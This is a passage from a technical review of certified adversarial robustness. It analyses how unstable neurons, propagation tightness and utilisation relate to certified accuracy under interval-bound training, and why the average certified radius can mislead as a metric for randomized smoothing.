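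Both patterns make sense because certified accuracy requires a robust network and a verifier that can prove its robustness. IBP's strict training loss leaves few unstable neurons, so the verifier can prove robustness for nearly every input on which the network is robust, but the same loss makes the network less accurate and less robust. SABR and MTL-IBP relax the loss, which allows more unstable neurons and better classification, and branch and bound can still handle most of the extra cases. PGD training has no term that keeps the bounds tight, so the network has too many unstable neurons for the verifier to handle, and its certified accuracy drops sharply even though its accuracy under attack is higher.

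Certified accuracy rises and then falls as the number of unstable neurons grows. With branch-and-bound verification, all six methods in CTBench are in the range where it rises. A looser training loss produces both the extra unstable neurons and the higher accuracy, so the neurons probably don't cause the accuracy gain.

This is compatible with De Bartolomeis and colleagues' proposal that unstable neurons make certified training less accurate, because they studied COAP, which depends more on bounds over the whole box than SABR and MTL-IBP do.

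### Fragmentation of the loss

Unstable neurons affect attacks as well as proofs. The network is linear as long as every ReLU stays in one state, and each switch changes the linear function. These switches divide the box around an image into linear pieces, and a box with more unstable neurons usually has more pieces. Mao and colleagues call this division loss fragmentation and measure it with the sampled count of unstable neurons.

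A gradient describes only the piece where the attack currently is, so PGD can more easily go in a wrong direction when there are many pieces. The lower fragmentation of certified networks may explain why MTL-IBP trains well with a single attack step in most settings. It also suggests that attacks estimate true robust accuracy better on certified networks than on others. Training at a larger radius did not necessarily reduce fragmentation further, so the number of pieces does not simply reflect the perturbation size the network was trained to withstand.

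### Propagation tightness

Interval bounds can be loose even when every neuron is stable. For example, a network without ReLUs might compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then add them to get y = 2x₁. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true range of y is [−2, 2]. IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, getting [−2, 2] for each, then adds the bounds to get [−4, 4] because it does not track that x₂ cancels.

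*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines propagation tightness as the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. In this example, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means IBP is exact, and a ratio near 0 means its bounds are almost useless. Shi and colleagues instead used "tightness" for the width of the IBP interval itself. Halving all the weights in this example narrows that interval but leaves the ratio at 0.5.

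Finding the best interval for a ReLU network takes too much computation, so Mao and colleagues keep every neuron in the state it has on the clean image and calculate the ratio for a very small box. On a small MNIST network, the result differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at radius 0.1. Because the calculation assumes that no neuron switches state, it measures the looseness from cancellations like the one above but not the looseness that unstable neurons add.

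High tightness restricts what a network can compute. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall weight matrix can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 of 100. This restriction helps explain why IBP training lowers clean accuracy.

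The team measured tightness on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. The accuracies in the table for COLT and IBP-R (an adversarial method with a weak interval penalty) come from earlier papers. The network is smaller than CTBench's, so the accuracies are not comparable with those above.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
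| PGD training | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, whose bounds are very loose, but at 8/255 the two methods with nearly exact bounds lead by more than three points. Even at 2/255, looser bounds do not always go with higher certified accuracy, since COLT has lower tightness than IBP-R and also lower certified accuracy.

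CTBench extends the comparison to its own six methods. At the small radii, MNIST 0.1 and CIFAR-10 2/255, it reports a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy, and the best networks have a tightness close to zero. The MNIST result is weaker because all six certified accuracies lie within 0.31 points, and SABR and STAPS swap ranks when results are averaged over three seeds.

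At the large radii, networks with similar tightness can differ clearly in certified accuracy, and the network with the highest certified accuracy does not always have the lowest tightness. This may be partly because some methods have nearly the same certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six methods were too close to rank reliably, so no internal measurement could have predicted their order.

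Tightness also reflects how a network was trained more than how robust it is. When Mao and colleagues varied the radius and the size of SABR's small box separately, tightness depended mainly on the size of the region that IBP had to cover in training. In CTBench, SABR's small box has a radius of 0.3/255 for the 2/255 benchmark and 5.6/255 for the 8/255 benchmark. The box radius grows by a factor of almost 19 while the test radius grows by a factor of four, so tightness should be much higher at 8/255.

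No single tightness value seems to be best. In a SABR experiment on CNN7 at radius 2/255, shrinking the small box improved clean and certified accuracy only until the box reached 0.4 of the full width, where tightness fell below 0.5. CTBench's best networks at the same radius have a tightness near zero.

Tightness is also of little use for comparing methods whose networks have different shapes. After IBP training, wider networks had lower tightness but fitted the training images better. The paper reports that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but its table contains one exception, IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

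### Model utilisation

Model utilisation, which Mao and colleagues define as the share of neurons that are active on the clean image, is relevant to Shi and colleagues' concern about dead neurons. Most neurons are inactive on a given image even under standard training, where utilisation is 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but higher clean and certified accuracy, which suggests that inactive neurons do not necessarily waste capacity. TAPS's lead in certified accuracy was 0.26 points and was consistent across seeds. At 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP did. CTBench interprets these results to mean that good methods adjust the number of active neurons to what the task requires.

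The accuracies give this interpretation little support. At 0.3, where IBP supposedly suffers from lower utilisation, its clean accuracy is at most 0.2 points below that of TAPS and MTL-IBP, and its average certified accuracy equals MTL-IBP's. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, including those with the highest certified accuracy. Adversarial training did, as on MNIST. This is consistent with a loss of capacity at large radii, but it does not distinguish the certified methods from one another.

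### When the measurements explain a difference and when they mislead

The measurements are most useful for comparing two networks with the same architecture and radius whose accuracies are known. If one network withstands attacks much better but has lower certified accuracy, many unstable neurons suggest that the verifier is the bottleneck, and a longer timeout or a stability penalty might help. If a network has few unstable neurons, high tightness and low clean accuracy, the training loss is probably too strict, and a faster verifier would barely raise certified accuracy, as with CTBench's IBP network at 2/255.

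Training can easily optimize these measurements in useless ways. A network that gives every image the same answer can have no unstable neurons. A network whose weights are all non-negative has a tightness of 1 but classifies poorly. The problem is milder in Xiao and colleagues' results at 8/255, where cutting unstable neurons from 277.8 to 54.2 raised certified accuracy by 1.37 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.74 points. Researchers therefore need to choose the weight of a penalty on any of these quantities by the certified and clean accuracy it produces, and the best weight will change with the radius and the verifier.

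A low count of unstable neurons doesn't guarantee fast verification. Across CTBench's six methods at 2/255, the correlation between the sampled count and the listed certification time is only about 0.66, so a team that cares about speed should measure the time directly.

Most of these measurements also assume ReLU neurons. A ReLU has two linear states, so one can count the neurons that switch between them. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid has no linear states, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that counts of unstable neurons are hard to extend to such networks. Utilisation has the same problem, because a sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly zero. The ratio that defines tightness still makes sense for other networks, but the fast way of computing it relies on fixed ReLU states. For 1-Lipschitz networks, which need no verifier, the number of unstable neurons doesn't affect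 how much computation a certificate takes.

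## Accuracy over many radii and the average certified radius

Measuring certified accuracy at many radii instead of one shows how a network does at larger radii and how many more images a verifier can certify at smaller ones. The results form a curve of certified accuracy against radius. The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises, because a proof for one radius also covers every smaller radius.

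The average certified radius (ACR) summarizes the curve of certified accuracy against radius as one number, the area under the curve. Each correctly classified test image gets the largest radius within which a verifier can prove that the classification stays correct, each misclassified image gets zero, and ACR is the mean of these values.

### Why ACR is the area under the curve

Let Rᵢ be the certified radius of image i in a test set of N images. The image raises the curve by 1/N from radius 0 to radius Rᵢ, so it adds a strip of area Rᵢ/N. Adding up the strips gives

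∫ CA(r) dr = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ = ACR,

where CA(r) is certified accuracy at radius r and the integral runs over all radii.

Suppose model A certifies 60 of 100 images to radius 0.5 and no further, while model B certifies 30 images to radius 1.2. A has an ACR of 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B has an ACR of 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36. B scores higher, although it certifies half as many images as A at radius 0.25.

Researchers can also compute the average only up to a maximum radius and divide it by that maximum. The result is the chance that a random image is certified against a change whose size is drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum. With a maximum of 0.5, A scores 60% and B scores 30%. They tie at 30% with a maximum of 1.0, and with a maximum of 1.2, A scores 25% and B still scores 30%. The ranking depends on the maximum, so researchers still have to decide which radii matter.

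### A separate training radius for each image

IBP training normally uses the same radius for every image. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) argues that this regularises networks too strongly, because some images are much harder to protect than others. Its method, ACERT, gives each image its own radius during training.

For each image, the program searches for the largest radius at which interval bounds still prove the correct class. Because the bounds loosen steadily as the radius grows, a standard root-finding algorithm can locate this radius, usually in two iterations. The program assigns radius zero to misclassified images and caps all radii at a set maximum. It then computes the IBP loss at the chosen radius, and reducing this loss increases the certifiable radius. As in IBP training, κ is the weight of the clean loss.

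The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with ACR as a percentage of the maximum radius, 8.8/255. The baseline is the 2021 version of IBP, and all certificates come from interval bounds.

| Training | κ | Clean | ACR | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 | 34.97 |
| IBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 40.70 | 23.71 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 | 26.61 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 41.20 | 24.41 |

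With κ at 0, ACERT and IBP have almost the same ACR, but ACERT certifies more images at small radii and has 13 points more clean accuracy, while IBP's certified accuracy is eight points higher at 8/255. Similarly, on TinyImageNet at 1/255, ACERT has a slightly higher ACR but certifies 12.42% of images, against IBP's 17.29%. On MNIST at 0.3, the two are level.

ACERT looks better than IBP when both methods have the same clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's ACR is 18% and IBP's is 9%. At 38% on TinyImageNet, the figures are 14% and 7%.

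Nurlanov and colleagues worry that some reported progress comes from picking different points on one trade-off curve. Their own results show how easily this could happen. They score networks by the geometric mean of clean accuracy and ACR. With κ at 0, ACERT scores 50.96 and IBP scores 44.91. When κ is tuned for both methods, the scores are 51.58 and 50.49, so ACERT's lead shrinks from about six points to about one.

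They also report that IBP with a tuned κ performs much like SABR when both are verified with interval bounds, but at small radii these bounds certify few of the images that SABR networks classify robustly. Kaulen and colleagues later published Pareto fronts based on branch-and-bound verification. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and the newer methods also lie close together on these fronts, but at 2/255 one SABR configuration beats every reported IBP result on both standard and certified accuracy.

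Interval bounds were a practical choice because finding a certified radius means verifying the same image several times. With branch and bound, each attempt could run to the timeout.

A simplified version of ACERT skips the root-finding and gives misclassified images radius zero and all others the current maximum. Its ACR was 42.37%, higher than that of either full ACERT network in the table, though its clean accuracy was only 54.35%. Dropping the robust loss on misclassified images was therefore enough to raise ACR above the baseline.

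### The certified radius in randomized smoothing

Most papers that report ACR are about randomized smoothing, which certifies ℓ2 radii. The method adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to an image many times, runs an ordinary network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer cannot change within a radius of

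R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and must exceed one half. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ.

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes using a first batch of noisy copies to determine the majority class and a second batch of N copies to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001. N is usually 100,000, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. But each image's samples yield a radius directly, so ACR takes no extra computation.

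Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that researchers should stop using this metric, known as ACR. They say it was first used for evaluation in Zhai, Dan and colleagues' *MACER* (2020), which introduced a training method that enlarges the certified radius of correctly classified images. They surveyed leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten papers that customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

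### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" gives the same answer for all N noisy copies of a cat image, so the lower bound on the probability of "cat" is α^(1/N). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, which gives every cat image a radius of about 3.81σ. All other images get a radius of zero, so with ten equally common classes the ACR is about 0.38σ.

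More samples bring the bound closer to 1, and Φ⁻¹ then grows without limit. For K equally common classes, ACR exceeds a target M once

N > ln α / ln Φ(K · M / σ).

The paper's proof prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.

However, the ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of samples. Ten million samples would raise it from 0.38σ to only 0.48σ, and reaching σ would take about 10^24. Raising σ increases the ACR much faster, because noise never changes the constant classifier's answer. At σ = 2.3, the "cat" classifier would have an ACR of about 0.88 with the usual 100,000 samples, above the highest CIFAR-10 value in the paper, 0.844 at σ = 1. Comparing methods at equal σ prevents this. At σ = 1, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.38, well below the weakest trained network's 0.534.

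### Rankings that change with the number of samples

The sampling budget can also change which classifier has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always predicts the same class. The other is right on every image, predicting the correct class with probability 0.9 under noise.

| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, always-right classifier |
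|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

These reversals happen when the scores are nearly equal. A more serious problem is that the constant classifier stays ahead permanently at larger sampling budgets. With 100,000 samples, it scores about 1.9 against 1.3, even though it misclassifies half the images.

Using too few samples can also make a reported radius uninformative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input. On one dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. All three equal 1.826σ, the most that 200 unanimous votes can certify at α = 0.001. So the vote was unanimous on at least about half the inputs, but the number of samples limited the median radius.

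### Easy images and hard images

ACR also depends unequally on different images. The radius grows with p at a rate of

dR/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the normal density. This is about 2.5σ at p = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They acknowledge that this doesn't make easy images easier to improve. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

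To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise ACR, they modified Gaussian training, which trains on noisy images. After 60 or 70 of 150 epochs, they discarded every CIFAR-10 training image that the network classified correctly on fewer than 40% or 50% of noisy copies, depending on σ. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1. They then sampled images with larger certified radii more often, and used an attack to find noise that still fooled the network on easy images.

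The table compares this recipe with plain Gaussian training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. The last five columns give certified accuracy in per cent at each radius.

| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | Modified Gaussian | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
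| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| 1.0 | Modified Gaussian | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 |

The modified recipe has the highest ACR at every σ, but only the lead at σ = 1 is clear. At σ = 0.25, it scored 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but its average over three runs was 0.561. On ImageNet, a version of the recipe achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

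At σ = 0.5, the recipe's ACR is almost 0.2 higher than that of Gaussian training, but its accuracy at radius zero is more than nine points lower. CAT-RS has a similar tradeoff. Both have much higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at large radii, so their higher ACR reflects a real gain there, and the paper acknowledges that the field has made progress.

Discarding images sometimes does little harm. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and increased certified accuracy at every positive radius in the table, while accuracy at radius zero fell by only 0.1 points. The attack on the noise, used alone, lowered accuracy at radius zero by 4.6 points. At σ = 1, however, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

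The experiments show that neglecting hard images can raise ACR, but they are weaker evidence that earlier methods succeeded for this reason. Sun and colleagues compared the average gradient size on easy and hard images as a rough measure of how much each group influenced training. The easy-to-hard ratio was 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which fits their account. But the Consistency method had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv (0.72 versus 0.68) despite a lower ratio (0.78 versus 1.00).

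### Reporting the distribution of p

For a fixed sampling budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all values of σ at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019. Their best ImageNet results were 49% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 37% at radius 1.0, with σ = 0.5. Such results show what a training method can achieve at each radius, but no single network achieves them all. The network with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at radius 1.0, because its largest possible radius with 100,000 samples is about 0.95.

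When budgets vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p across the test set, estimated with many samples. A reader can then look up, for each value from 0.5 to 1, the share of images that the network classifies correctly at least that often under noise.

The paper gives the example of a device that can process only 100 samples per image, with α = 0.01 and σ = 1. Certifying radius 0.5 then requires p to be at least 0.81. The modified Gaussian network reaches this on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% with the full number of samples. The calculation doesn't require running the network again.

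For a given σ, N and α, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy, since each p corresponds to one radius. The paper converts each into the other. Unlike the curve, the distribution does not depend on α, and a reader can apply it to other budgets. Readers can't use it to compare networks with different σ directly, because p = 0.9 corresponds to a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

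One network is better than another at every budget only if its share is higher at every p above one half, and often neither network meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the modified Gaussian network has the highest ACR but is the worst of the seven tested for p below 0.75. A researcher who must choose one network automatically, as in a hyperparameter search, still needs a rule for such cases.

### The case for ACR, and which objections carry over

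ACR ranks methods by the area under their certified accuracy curves. If one curve is above another at every radius, it also has the larger area, so at a fixed budget ACR can mislead only when the curves cross. ACR also includes radii that a table of selected values would miss.

ACR counts misclassified images as zero, which gives some protection against trading accuracy for larger radii. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with σ from 0.12 to 3. As σ increased, the mean radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80, because the certified radius is proportional to σ. ACR rose from 0.28 to about 0.5, then fell to 0.32 because the networks misclassified more images.

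This protection is limited, however. Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average certified radius (ACR) barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.50, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 42.4% to 20.8%. Certified accuracy at one radius can also hide such a difference, because it too is an average over classes.

Crossing curves are also a problem in deterministic certified training, which includes IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For example, the curves for ACERT and IBP cross. Neglecting hard images can raise certified accuracy there, just as it can raise ACR, because an image that the verifier can't certify adds nothing to either metric, however close it comes to being certified.

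The constant classifier is an even simpler problem for deterministic methods, because a verifier can certify it at any radius without sampling. Its ACR is infinite unless the evaluation sets a maximum radius, as Nurlanov and colleagues do. With a maximum, it scores 10% on ten balanced classes, well below a network that scores 41%.

The certified radius grows steeply near p = 1 because of Φ⁻¹, so this effect is specific to smoothing, and so is the dependence on the number of noise samples. In deterministic certification, the closest equivalent to the number of samples is the choice of verifier and timeout, which can reverse rankings under ACR as it does under certified accuracy.

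### Reporting after the critique

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal to the critique, and some researchers still use ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how much ACR and certified accuracy fall with fewer samples. The loss in certified accuracy at a particular radius depends on the model and dataset, so the paper derives a general result only for an average over thresholds. Averaging is reasonable here because the aim is to predict the effect of the number of samples, not to rank training methods.

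Other recent papers report accuracy at separate radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports it at six ℓ1 radii. Such tables were common before the critique, so they are weak evidence that the critique changed anyone's practice.

The clearest change comes from three of the critique's own authors. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed network to choose σ separately for each image. Their main tables give certified accuracy at up to 11 radii and no ACR. On ImageNet, they compare the method with Multiscale, an earlier way of varying σ:

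| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area up to radius 2.0 of about 0.94 for dual smoothing and 0.89 for Multiscale. An average certified radius computed this way would rank dual smoothing first without showing that its accuracy at radius 2.0 is more than eight percentage points lower than Multiscale's, which matters to anyone who expects changes that large.
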